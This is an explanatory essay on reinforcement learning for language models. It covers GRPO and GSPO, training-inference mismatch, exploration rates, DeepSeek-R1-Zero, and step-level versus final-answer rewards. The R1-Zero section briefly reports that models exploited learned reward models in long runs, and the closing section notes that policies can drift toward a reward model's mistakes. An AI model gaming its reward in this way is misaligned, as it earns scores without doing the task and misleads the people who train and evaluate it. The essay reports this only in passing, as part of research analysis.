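The value network also has to predict the success of a policy that keeps changing. Its errors feed into the advantage of every token and move the policy in a wrong direction, which makes the next predictions harder. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, the Qwen researchers explain that they gave up on value networks because they found it "inherently difficult (if not impossible)" to obtain reliable ones by a general method.

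### Was the vocabulary to blame?

Ramamurthy and colleagues suspected that deep reinforcement learning was too wasteful and unstable, and built an open-source library, RL4LMs, to test the idea. It let researchers train language models with several reinforcement learning algorithms and any reward they chose. It included a variant of PPO called NLPO (natural language policy optimisation), which removes unlikely tokens from those the model can choose.

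NLPO keeps a second copy of the policy and periodically updates it to match the current policy. At each position, this copy picks out the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than, say, 0.9, and the policy may only choose from that set. This mask therefore adapts to the context and to what the policy has recently learned.

Ramamurthy and colleagues compared the methods on seven tasks, including summarisation, translation and dialogue, using models of 117 to 220 million parameters. NLPO generally did better than PPO, but often only slightly. In one task, the model had to continue a film review as positively as possible, and a classifier scored the sentiment from 0 to 1. PPO scored 0.602 and NLPO 0.611, and their text was almost equally natural. When both started from a supervised fine-tuned model, PPO did slightly better, scoring 0.626 to NLPO's 0.620.

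If vocabulary size had been the main cause of instability, removing most of the vocabulary should have helped far more. Pretraining has in effect already done this. An uncertainty of 3 bits per token is equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely tokens, even when the vocabulary contains 50,000.

Other factors had larger effects. Dropout, a routine technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, often made the training loss diverge. When the initial model could hardly do a task, PPO and NLPO needed supervised fine-tuning first. Without it, the KL penalty kept the policy close to a model that was bad at the task, and the policy learned to repeat pieces of its input. Reinforcement learning still needs a good starting model. *ACLArena* (2026) reports that agents trained on search tasks without supervised examples produced many badly formatted answers and a growing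 share of answers that ran past the length limit.

### GRPO and a group of four answers

GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, dispenses with the value network. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains, that network is typically as large as the policy, and GRPO estimates the baseline from a group of answers to the same prompt instead. If the group's rewards are $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

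$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Suppose the model makes four attempts to add up the primes below 20 and only one arrives at 77. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Attempt | Result | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
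| Adds all eight primes | 77 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| Leaves out 2 | 75 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Counts 1 as a prime | 78 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Leaves out 17 | 60 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, and the update is clipped as in PPO. If three of the four attempts had been right, each correct one would have received an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. Rarer results therefore get more weight. A single success in a group of 16, for example, has an advantage of 3.87. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group's rewards provide no training signal.

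Dividing by the standard deviation also removes one problem that Henderson and colleagues documented, sensitivity to the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by ten, so the advantages stay the same.

These simplifications require extra sampling, because GRPO needs several attempts at every prompt. GRPO also lacks the value network's separate estimate for each token, which a later section discusses. But a language model can restart from the same prompt as often as needed, so a group of attempts is easy to produce. The group's average reward also can't stop matching the policy's performance, as a badly trained value network's estimates can.

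A verifiable reward makes the reward model unnecessary as well. Some recipes, including the one in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, also drop the KL penalty and with it the reference model, which leaves only the policy out of PPO's four networks. Group-relative advantages and clipping are still commonly used. For example, *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) uses both to train DeepSeek-V4-Flash and clips the probability ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2.

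### Two programs and two probabilities

Simpler training did not stop the collapses. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), another paper from the Qwen team, reports that GRPO runs on very large models often broke down permanently. Restoring an earlier saved copy and changing the settings did not fix them.

One cause of the instability was in the software. Sampling long answers is slow, so developers use a fast program such as vLLM or SGLang to generate the answers and a different program to compute the updates. Both load the same parameters but give slightly different probabilities to the same token. Computers round after each addition, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of its terms, and the two programs add in different orders. The order can also depend on how many other requests a program is handling. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues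 (2026) changed only the load on SGLang, and its answers to 33 of GSM8K's 1,319 problems changed.

These differences matter because the policy gradient assumes that the model being updated wrote the answers. With two programs, even a batch generated with the current parameters is slightly off-policy. The mismatch can be larger for long answers, because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the two programs' probabilities differ by 0.01% on each token, always in the same direction, their probabilities for a 10,000-token answer differ by a factor of 2.7.

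*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that a mismatch between the sampling and training programs' probabilities can ruin a run by itself. The paper introduces VeXact, a sampling program that reproduces the training program's probabilities exactly, and compares it with vLLM on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using a plain policy gradient in both runs. With vLLM, the average training reward rose to 0.574, then fell to 0.255 after step 280, and the reward on AIME problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the training reward reached 0.753 and the AIME reward reached 0.534, and both were still improving.

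They found the same pattern with GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and the usual practice of recomputing the old probabilities in the training program, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, and was close to zero after step 1,665. Training with VeXact was also stable with two other random seeds. Early in the decline, the standard measures of how far the policy had moved looked normal, so they would have given a developer no warning.

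Irpan had complained that he couldn't tell a bug from bad luck. In these runs, a software bug caused the kind of sudden failure that researchers had blamed on reinforcement learning itself. The experiments cover only mathematics and models of up to 30 billion parameters, and they can't explain why a pendulum agent failed in 2018. But they show that at least some of the instability was an engineering problem.

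### Why mixture-of-experts models collapse more easily

Many of the largest language models use a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. This saves computation, but it also amplifies small numerical differences. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can switch the token from one to the other, which changes the rest of the calculation.

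Updates also cause switches between experts. In the 48-layer Qwen3 model, Zheng and colleagues found that a single update changed roughly 10% of the experts that the same text activated. PPO's ratio $w_t$ then compares probabilities from two partly different networks, so it fluctuates sharply for reasons unrelated to learning. Clipping protects against this only partly, because for a token in a wrong answer it limits how small the ratio can become but not how large. A single upward jump can therefore dominate an update.

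The Qwen team first dealt with this through routing replay, which records the experts each token used and forces the same choice during training. GRPO needed routing replay to converge properly on their model. But routing replay takes extra memory and communication, and it trains the model along routes that the model might no longer choose by itself.

Their alternative is the subject of *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, or GSPO. It replaces the separate token ratios with one ratio for the whole answer,

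$$s(y)=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Suppose a switched expert doubles the probability of one token in an answer of 10,000. GRPO gives that token a ratio of 2, while the ratio of the whole answer in GSPO is about 1.00007. GSPO then keeps or drops entire answers, with limits of only 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it. In the Qwen team's comparison, it discarded about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned faster, without routing replay.

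They concluded that GRPO's objective was "ill-posed", because the reward judges a whole answer while the ratios treat tokens separately. Their own later work weakens that conclusion. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng and colleagues showed that token ratios give a good approximation to the whole-answer objective as long as every ratio stays close to 1. If the ratio of token $t$ is $1+\delta_t$, then

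$$\prod_t(1+\delta_t)\approx1+\sum_t\delta_t,$$

and the neglected terms are products of small numbers. Token ratios therefore fail when something pushes them away from 1, such as a mismatch between programs, a switched expert or too many updates on one batch.

### Which fixes have held up

The same paper tested this account in experiments that took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. The experiments deliberately made the mismatch severe by running the sampling program at lower numerical precision than the training program. When each batch was used for only one update, the most stable method was the basic policy gradient with a correction for the mismatch. The correction multiplied each token's contribution by its probability in the training program divided by its probability in the sampling program. Without it, training quickly collapsed. In 2022, Ramamurthy and colleagues had left the basic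 policy gradient out of their tests because they considered PPO strictly superior.

When the Qwen team split each batch into several updates, the correction was no longer enough, and runs without clipping or without routing replay collapsed early. Once training was stable, its results were predictable enough that three versions of a small model, each given supervised examples from a different source, ended at about the same accuracy. The results of Henderson and colleagues' agents, by contrast, depended on the seed. The Qwen result comes from only one team and one kind of task.

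Correcting for the sampling probabilities is now well established, and the VeXact experiments show why it works, but the best form of the correction is less clear. The exact ratio can be very large for a few tokens, so developers limit it in various ways. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K and compared eight existing remedies with a new one. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for some of these remedies.

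| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.9% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| No correction | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Cap on each token's ratio (TIS) | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| Leaving out tokens with extreme ratios (IcePop) | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| One ratio per answer (GSPO) | 28.9% | 36.5% | 69.2% |
| More precise number format (FP16) | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
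| Cap that depends on confidence (CIS) | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

GSPO was the best of the older methods on the Qwen3 model and the worst on Qwen1.5, where it did no better than the model before training. Many of the differences on the other two models were within the variation between seeds. CIS, the new method, came first in every column, but these results come only from its inventors. It allows a large ratio for tokens with a low probability under the model and keeps the ratio very close to 1 for tokens that were nearly certain. With the inventors' setting, the cap on the ratio is 2.15 for a token with a probability of 0.5 and 1.02 for one with a probability of 0.99.

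These experiments still show the old sensitivity to small choices. On Qwen1.5, a fixed cap of 2 gave an average accuracy of 31.4%. Lowering the cap to 1.13 cut accuracy to 8.9%, far below that of the untrained model. Yu and colleagues found that the tighter cap lowered accuracy by acting mostly on tokens the model was unsure about.

Developers use different combinations of these methods. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) adds a rule to GRPO that leaves out below-average answers if the policy has moved too far from the probabilities recorded during sampling. *ACLArena* uses GSPO at every stage of training, and *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) uses it because GRPO is often unstable on large mixture-of-experts models. Routing replay remains common, but whether it helps is unsettled. It brought no gain in the Qwen experiments that used one update per batch. *PR2* (2026) reports that recorded routes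 go out of date as the router learns, and proposes predicting the router's changes instead.

All of these methods limit the damage after a mismatch has occurred. A more thorough solution is to make both programs compute identical probabilities, as VeXact does. Until recently this made sampling much slower, because the software had to use one conservative way of adding numbers in every situation. In tests by Xin and colleagues, the existing exact modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Their own system, Detent, keeps the fast calculations and holds constant only the few choices that depend on the load. Sampling for reinforcement learning then took 1.03 times as long per token as usual, and a complete training step took at most 1.18 times as long. In their GRPO comparison, the standard run collapsed, while the run with matching probabilities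 stayed stable. Detent dates from November 2026, so it is too new to count as established, but with so little slowdown, developers have little reason to accept the mismatch.

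## Could a model find a rewarded answer by sampling?

Even stable training can't reinforce an answer that the model never writes, so the model has to find a good one by sampling. Researchers call this the exploration problem. It looked hopeless for text at first, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>94</sup> different 20-token texts, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

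### One success in sixteen attempts

Whether a model can find a rewarded answer by sampling depends on its success rate $p$, the total probability it gives to all the texts that would pass the check. The number of possible texts is a poor guide to $p$, because a model does not sample them evenly. A model with random parameters gives every token roughly the same probability. It has to pick two particular tokens in a row to answer the primes problem with "77" and then stop, which happens about once in 2.5 billion attempts. A pretrained model with an equally large vocabulary may do this once in four attempts.

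In $n$ independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Developers using GRPO often sample attempts in groups of 16. If the success rate is 0.1, about 81% of such groups contain a success. At 0.001, only 1.6% do, and the rest give no signal because every attempt has the same score.

The last column of the table applies this to a run as long as DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which had 32 questions at each of 10,400 steps, or 332,800 groups. The calculation assumes that every question has the same success rate and that training never changes it.

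| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 16 with at least one success | Such groups in 332,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 271,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 49,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 5,300 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 5 |

A model may therefore still learn from a problem that it solves once in a thousand attempts, but this takes many samples. If it solved the problem once in a million attempts, the entire run would contain about five successes. Success rates also change during training. If practice on easier problems raises the rate on a harder one from 0.001 to 0.01, the harder one yields a useful group about nine times as often.

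Easy problems waste attempts too. If the model solves a problem 99% of the time, all 16 attempts succeed in 85% of groups. A group whose attempts are all correct or all wrong can even do harm if the reward also has smaller parts, such as a bonus for good style. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, so when the attempts differ only slightly, the division turns that small difference into a large update. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, left out the division for this reason when training its own programming model, according to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

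### The right token had to start in second place

The most detailed early evidence that exploration would fail on text comes from machine translation. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Choshen, Fox and colleagues asked what a policy gradient could still change in a translation system after supervised training.

They first simulated the choice of a single token. Their small model had one adjustable score for each of 30,715 tokens, and they copied the starting scores from a real translation system to make the probabilities realistic. They designated one token as correct and gave it a reward of 2. Any other token among the ten most probable at the start earned 1, and the rest earned 0. The model then repeatedly sampled tokens and updated its scores.

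Within 100,000 steps, the right token became the most probable only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps. Choshen and colleagues estimated that real translation systems received about a million steps. They had also made the task easier than a real one by using a reward without noise and a learning rate, which sets the size of each update, about a thousand times the usual value.

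The mathematics of the policy gradient explains the slow progress. Suppose token $i$ has score $\theta_i$, probability $p_i$ and reward $r_i$, and the average reward is $\bar r$. The average push on its score is then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_i}=p_i\,(r_i-\bar r).$$

Training initially reinforces a token with a probability of 0.1% a hundredth as fast as an equally rewarded token with a probability of 10%, because the model samples it a hundredth as often. Meanwhile, training keeps reinforcing the most probable tokens, even though their rewards are smaller. In the simulation, the entropy of the model's choice fell from 3 to about 0.001 in 100,000 steps, by which point the model almost always picked the same token. Choshen and colleagues called this sharpening the "peakiness effect".

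They then trained a real system that translated German into English, with a reward based on BLEU. The score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every translation, which carries no information about quality, the score rose to 30.72.

A constant reward has no effect on average, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't bias the update. But the model mostly samples its most likely tokens, so most updates raise their probability a little, and only an occasional update lowers it a lot. A translation system sees the same context only a handful of times during training, so the large correction often never happens. The output distribution therefore becomes sharper, and earlier research on text generation had found that sharper probabilities can improve scores by themselves.

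Choshen and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning was likely to help only if the pretrained system was already "nearly" correct, and that some of the published gains might be unrelated to the reward. The system's first choice was wrong in about a third of contexts. In about half of these, the right token was not among the top three and, judging by the simulation, had little chance of becoming the first choice.

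### What a constant reward did on unfamiliar text

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that the system in the earlier experiment had little left to learn from rewards, because Choshen and colleagues had applied them to the same text it had already been trained on. Kiegeland and Kreutzer tested this setup again, but they also took a system trained on general text and used rewards to adapt it to transcribed talks. The system received only a BLEU score for its own translations of the talks, never the human translations.

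The table shows their BLEU scores for both cases. All but the first and last rows describe training with rewards.

| Further training | Familiar text | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward, rescaled to include negative values | 34.30 | 23.50 |
| BLEU reward minus its running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| The same, with slightly less random sampling | 34.51 | 24.86 |
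| Minimum risk training, five samples per sentence | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Supervised training on human translations | – | 29.38 |

In the new domain, the constant reward left the score at 20.35, while subtracting a running average from an informative reward raised it to 24.53. Sharpening the output can't explain the gains here, since the constant reward sharpened it more than any other method in the comparison without raising the score. Lowering the learning rate improved the constant-reward result by only about 0.1.

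The best reward-based method, minimum risk training, samples several translations of each sentence and compares them, much as GRPO later did with answers. It produced about three-quarters of the improvement that came from supervised training on the human translations. On familiar text, no method gained much more than half a point, which is consistent with the small gain that Choshen and colleagues reported.

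The reply also weakened the claim about ranks. When Kiegeland and Kreutzer made the sampling more random, more of the right tokens moved up from the lowest ranks. But they accepted the more basic point that the starting model has to be good. They wrote that all of their methods would fail from a random start, because no sample would earn a reward.

Their results refute the suspicion that rewards make no difference in translation. The claim that a model has to start out nearly correct still holds in a weaker form, since "nearly correct" is easier to achieve in some tasks than in others. The simulation counted exactly one token as right at each position and treated each choice separately. A mathematics problem has many acceptable solutions, which differ in wording, order and method. A checker that looks only at the final answer accepts all of them, so the model needs only a reasonable chance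 of writing one. A real network also uses the same parameters for every problem, so practising on some problems can improve its performance on others it has never solved.

### Warm starts and self-made examples

Researchers had known a workaround for the exploration problem since at least 2015, when Ranzato and colleagues trained on human translations before gradually introducing rewards. *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2018), a survey, still described their method, MIXER, as the remedy for a large vocabulary and a random start. But *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016) reports that MIXER was very sensitive to the timing of the shift to rewards and to settings such as the learning rate.

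A warm start also needs examples of the behaviour the developer wants. Human translations are plentiful, but step-by-step solutions to reasoning problems are expensive to write. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write the solutions itself. They gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, a few worked examples in its prompt and had it write solutions to thousands of questions with known answers. They kept the solutions that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model.

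This is close to a policy gradient without a baseline, and like one, it gets no signal from the model's failures. Zelikman and colleagues found that progress therefore stopped once the model could solve no new problems.

Their remedy was to put the right answer in the prompt as a hint and ask the model for reasoning that led to it. They then trained the model on this reasoning as if it had produced it without the hint. One round of training raised accuracy on two-digit addition from less than 1% to 32%. Without hints, the model did poorly on sums of each length until it had mastered sums one digit shorter.

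On GSM8K word problems, the same method raised accuracy from 3.1% to 10.7%. By the end, the model had usable solutions for only 28.7% of the training problems, including 0.5 percentage points from hints, and it learned nothing from the rest. When Zelikman and colleagues made the sampling more random, the model found more right answers, but many of the extra ones followed from bad reasoning, and training on them made the model worse. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not begin to improve with the method even on addition.

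A year and a half later, in *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind tried a similar loop, which they called ReST-EM, on much larger models. They sampled 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and 64 programs for each of 2,342 coding tasks from the APPS dataset. An automatic check removed the failures. They kept at most ten of the remaining solutions per problem, so that easy problems would not dominate, and fine-tuned the original model on those.

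It improved accuracy on MATH by 5.9 points for a smaller version of Google's PaLM 2 and by 6.3 points for the largest. On APPS the gains were 5.6 and 6.4 points. A model trained on its own solutions also did better than one trained on solutions that people had written, when both used one solution per question for the same 5,000 or so MATH questions. The team had no correct samples for the rest of the dataset, about a third of the questions.

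On MATH, most of the improvement came in the first round, and on APPS a second round made the results worse. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, which suggests that the model was overfitting, meaning that it was learning those particular problems instead of how to solve new ones. Singh and colleagues had chosen a few large rounds over continuous reinforcement learning because they thought constant sampling and updating would take too much compute for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

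In December 2023, a sceptic could fairly read this as evidence that training on rewards brings a modest improvement and then stops helping. The model could find right answers by sampling, but training on them raised its score by only about six points. Nobody had yet published a run that continued for thousands of updates on fresh samples from a very strong model.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which DeepSeek published in January 2025, describes two models. One of them, R1-Zero, had no supervised stage to give it a warm start on human solutions, so its first successes had to come from what it had learned by predicting text.

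The base model, meaning the model fresh from pretraining, was DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The prompt required a reasoning process between one pair of tags and an answer between another, and included no instructions on how to reason.

The reward came from two equally weighted rules. One checked whether the answer was correct, by comparing it with a reference answer in mathematics or running test cases on a program. The other checked whether the model had used the tags. The second rule is much easier to satisfy, so the model can still learn the format from a group in which every answer is wrong. The team left mathematical proofs out of the training problems because they are hard to check automatically. It also avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it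 had seen models exploit them in long runs.

Over the 10,400 steps of training, the model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 with one attempt per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the team took the most common of 16 answers to each problem, accuracy reached 86.7%. The model improved first on easy problems. On MATH, its accuracy on the three easiest of five levels quickly reached 90% to 95%, while its accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90% over the run.

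Answers grew longer throughout training, although neither rule rewarded length. The team cut answers off at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, then doubled the limit, and both length and accuracy jumped. Words associated with checking, such as "mistake", "verify" and "however", became five to seven times as frequent as at the start. The word "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000.

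Longer answers ease the exploration problem because a model that notices an error can try again within the same answer, using what went wrong, which it can't do across separate samples. When Guo and colleagues took the most common of 64 answers from GPT-4o, its AIME accuracy rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. R1-Zero had apparently learned to do some of the searching within each answer, which made each sample more likely to earn a reward.

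One objection is that the base model had already seen such reasoning. DeepSeek says it trained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books, but some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, and much of the text was about mathematics and code. The team therefore also tested the method on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before o1 was announced. After about 10,000 updates, the model solved 22.3% of the AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. On the AIME 2025, which was written after the base model's release, it solved 18.1%, compared with 4.6%. The gain is much smaller than R1-Zero's, but it can't come from copying o1's style of reasoning.

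Another objection is that the 2024 exam, or discussions of it, may have been in the pretraining data. DeepSeek removed texts that shared ten-word sequences with the test questions, but paraphrases can pass this filter. However, R1, the more polished model that followed R1-Zero, solved about 75% of the AIME 2025, against 79.8% of the 2024 exam, so memorised answers can account for only a small part of its 2024 score.

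### How much credit belongs to the base model?

The simplest explanation for R1-Zero's success, that a verifiable reward replaced an unreliable one, cannot be complete. Zelikman and colleagues already had automatic checks of the same kind in 2022, as did Singh and colleagues in 2023. They gained about 8 points on GSM8K and 6 on MATH, whereas R1-Zero gained 62 on a harder exam, although these tests are not directly comparable.

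DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on a model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. Neither improved meaningfully on the AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves and didn't make good use of the extra text. Models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters improved substantially. Guo and colleagues attributed the difference to the capacity of the base model.

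Size alone is a poor explanation for their result with Qwen2-Math-7B, since that model also has 7 billion parameters but specializes in mathematics. The success rate at the start of training seems a better explanation. Greater size and pretraining on the right subject both raise that rate, and either may be enough to make right answers common in the samples. This is an inference, because DeepSeek did not publish its failed models' starting success rates on the training problems.

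A comparison on Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba, comes closer to isolating the effect of exploration. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved 47.0% of the AIME 2024 problems. When DeepSeek instead fine-tuned the same base model on 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that its larger models had written, it solved 72.6%. The model could evidently learn much better reasoning than it found by itself, though exploration may not account for the entire gap, because the examples also contain far more information than rewards do.

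The checker accounts for a different part of the result. DeepSeek's chat model V3 was trained from the same base model as R1-Zero, through supervised fine-tuning and more conventional reinforcement learning, and it solved 39.2% of the AIME 2024 problems. R1-Zero solved almost twice as many. The base model's ability was therefore not enough by itself, and supervised examples had not brought out all of it. A reliable check let DeepSeek continue training for thousands of steps, long enough for initially rare solutions to become common and for the model to start solving harder problems. Sampling fresh answers at every step, which Singh and colleagues had avoided because of the compute it required, probably helped too, but DeepSeek ran no experiment to isolate its effect.

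Reinforcement learning needs both a base model that sometimes succeeds and a reliable way to check its answers. If the model almost never succeeds, even the best checker gives almost every answer a reward of zero. If the check is unreliable, training can't reliably reward right answers over wrong ones. Mostly the base models have changed, since exact-match checks are old and models that solve a sixth of the AIME before any fine-tuning are recent. DeepSeek similarly writes that its base model could already produce plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning could identify and strengthen the good ones. Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or only brings out existing ones is a separate question.

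### Lower pretraining loss, higher reward

If the starting success rate matters this much, better pretraining should improve the reinforcement learning that follows. Cursor tested this while developing Composer 2, a model for software engineering. It started with Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and pretrained it further on a large dataset of mostly code before beginning reinforcement learning.

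The test used a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. Cursor continued its pretraining with three amounts of computation, each a fixed multiple of the one before. It then gave all three versions the same short supervised fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning run. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the versions with a lower loss (a smaller error in predicting code) reached a higher reward after the same number of steps.

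This connects the two stages more directly than DeepSeek's comparison of different base models, because only the amount of pretraining varied. The evidence is limited to three versions of one model and one kind of task. A higher final reward also doesn't show that reinforcement learning improved the versions with more pretraining by a larger amount, since they may have started with higher rewards.

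The sampling calculation also gives a reason to expect faster learning, at least on hard problems. If extra pretraining raises the success rate on a problem from 0.001 to 0.01, the share of 16-attempt groups with at least one success rises from 1.6% to 15%. Without the extra pretraining, a developer would need about 160 attempts per group to get the same share.

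## Can one verdict at the end teach thousands of steps?

When a sampled answer earns a reward, the policy gradient reinforces all of it, including parts that didn't contribute to its success. Working out which steps of an attempt caused its success or failure is called credit assignment. The problem is extreme for language models because they may generate tens of thousands of tokens before receiving a single pass or fail.

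### Two attempts at the primes problem

Suppose a model makes two attempts to add up the primes below 20. The first is correct until a mistake in the last addition. The second begins with a false statement but reaches the right answer because its errors cancel out. If these two attempts form the whole group, GRPO gives every token in the first an advantage of −1 and every token in the second an advantage of +1.

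| Step | Failed attempt (advantage −1) | Successful attempt (advantage +1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A prime has exactly two divisors, so 1 is not prime. | Every prime is odd. (wrong) |
| 2 | The primes are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. | The primes are 3, 5, 9, 11, 13, 17 and 19. (wrong) |
| 3 | 2 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 17, 11 + 13 = 24, 17 + 19 = 36 | 3 + 5 + 9 = 17, 11 + 13 = 24, 17 + 19 = 36 |
| 4 | 17 + 24 + 36 = 67 (wrong) | 17 + 24 + 36 = 77 |

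The update makes the correct list of primes less likely and the claim that every prime is odd more likely. It pushes only three of the eight steps in the right direction.

Longer answers make this worse. For an answer of $T$ tokens with advantage $A$, the update is

$$A\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t,\qquad g_t=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

If a token has no influence on the result, its term averages to zero over many samples, for the same reason that a baseline does, but in any one sample it still moves the parameters in an arbitrary direction. The variances of these movements add up, so the noise in an update averaged over $N$ attempts of $T$ tokens each is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{T/N}$. Answers 100 times as long make the update about ten times as noisy, and a developer needs 100 times as many attempts to bring the noise back down. If success depends on a single decision,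 the useful part of the update stays the same size however much text surrounds that decision.

### Marking every step

In 2022 and 2023, the natural remedy seemed to be rewarding each step (process supervision) rather than only the final answer (outcome supervision). In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two at DeepMind, using a 70-billion-parameter model and school-level math problems from GSM8K. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often human raters found at least one wrong step behind a right answer.

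For outcome supervision, they used Zelikman and colleagues' method without the hints and sampled 96 solutions to each problem. For process supervision, they fine-tuned the model on complete solutions written by people.

They also trained two reward models. One learned only from final answers, while the other also learned from raters who marked the first serious mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. In the first two rows of the table, the most common of 96 answers to each test problem counted as the final answer. In the last three rows, a reward model guided the training and then helped choose among the 96 answers.

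| Training | Wrong final answer | Flawed reasoning behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement on final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement with the outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement with the outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement with the step reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

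Final-answer feedback was thus about as good as worked solutions at producing right answers, although it needed at most four tokens of labels per problem instead of hundreds. But it led to more flawed reasoning. In one example, the model correctly calculated that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, after writing that "there are 2 days in a day". The figures for flawed reasoning are rough because raters checked only 200 right answers per model. The 19.8% is the average of two rates, 7.9% when an error counted only if both raters saw it and 31.7% when one rater was enough.

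When the labels were used to train a reward model, step labels brought no visible advantage over final-answer labels. Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason. The outcome reward model was trained only on final-answer labels, yet its predictions agreed with those labels 77% of the time and with human step labels 85% of the time. It had learned to judge steps from final verdicts alone, probably because recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. The researchers warned that this might be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer.

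*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) reported a much better result for step labels, using harder problems and far more labels. People marked the steps of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first mistake. This produced 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Most of these solutions were wrong but rated highly by the current reward model, which would have learned little from obvious failures.

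The reward model, built from GPT-4, estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. A solution with ten steps at 0.95 each therefore scores 0.60. When used to select the best of many sampled solutions, the model chose a correct one for 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples each, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

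The large reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained small ones on identical solutions, changing only the type of label. Models trained on step labels did better at every dataset size. The researchers attributed this to credit assignment. On hard problems, nearly every solution contains an error, so labeling a solution "wrong" adds little information, while locating the error adds a lot. They suggested that the earlier study had found the two types of label equally effective because it had few step labels.

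The experiment did not include training with step rewards, though people often took the result as a case for it. The model that wrote the solutions stayed fixed, and Lightman and colleagues left reinforcement learning for future work. Choosing among a fixed model's answers is a milder test of a reward model than reinforcement learning, where the answers can shift towards the reward model's mistakes.

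### A second network to value each step

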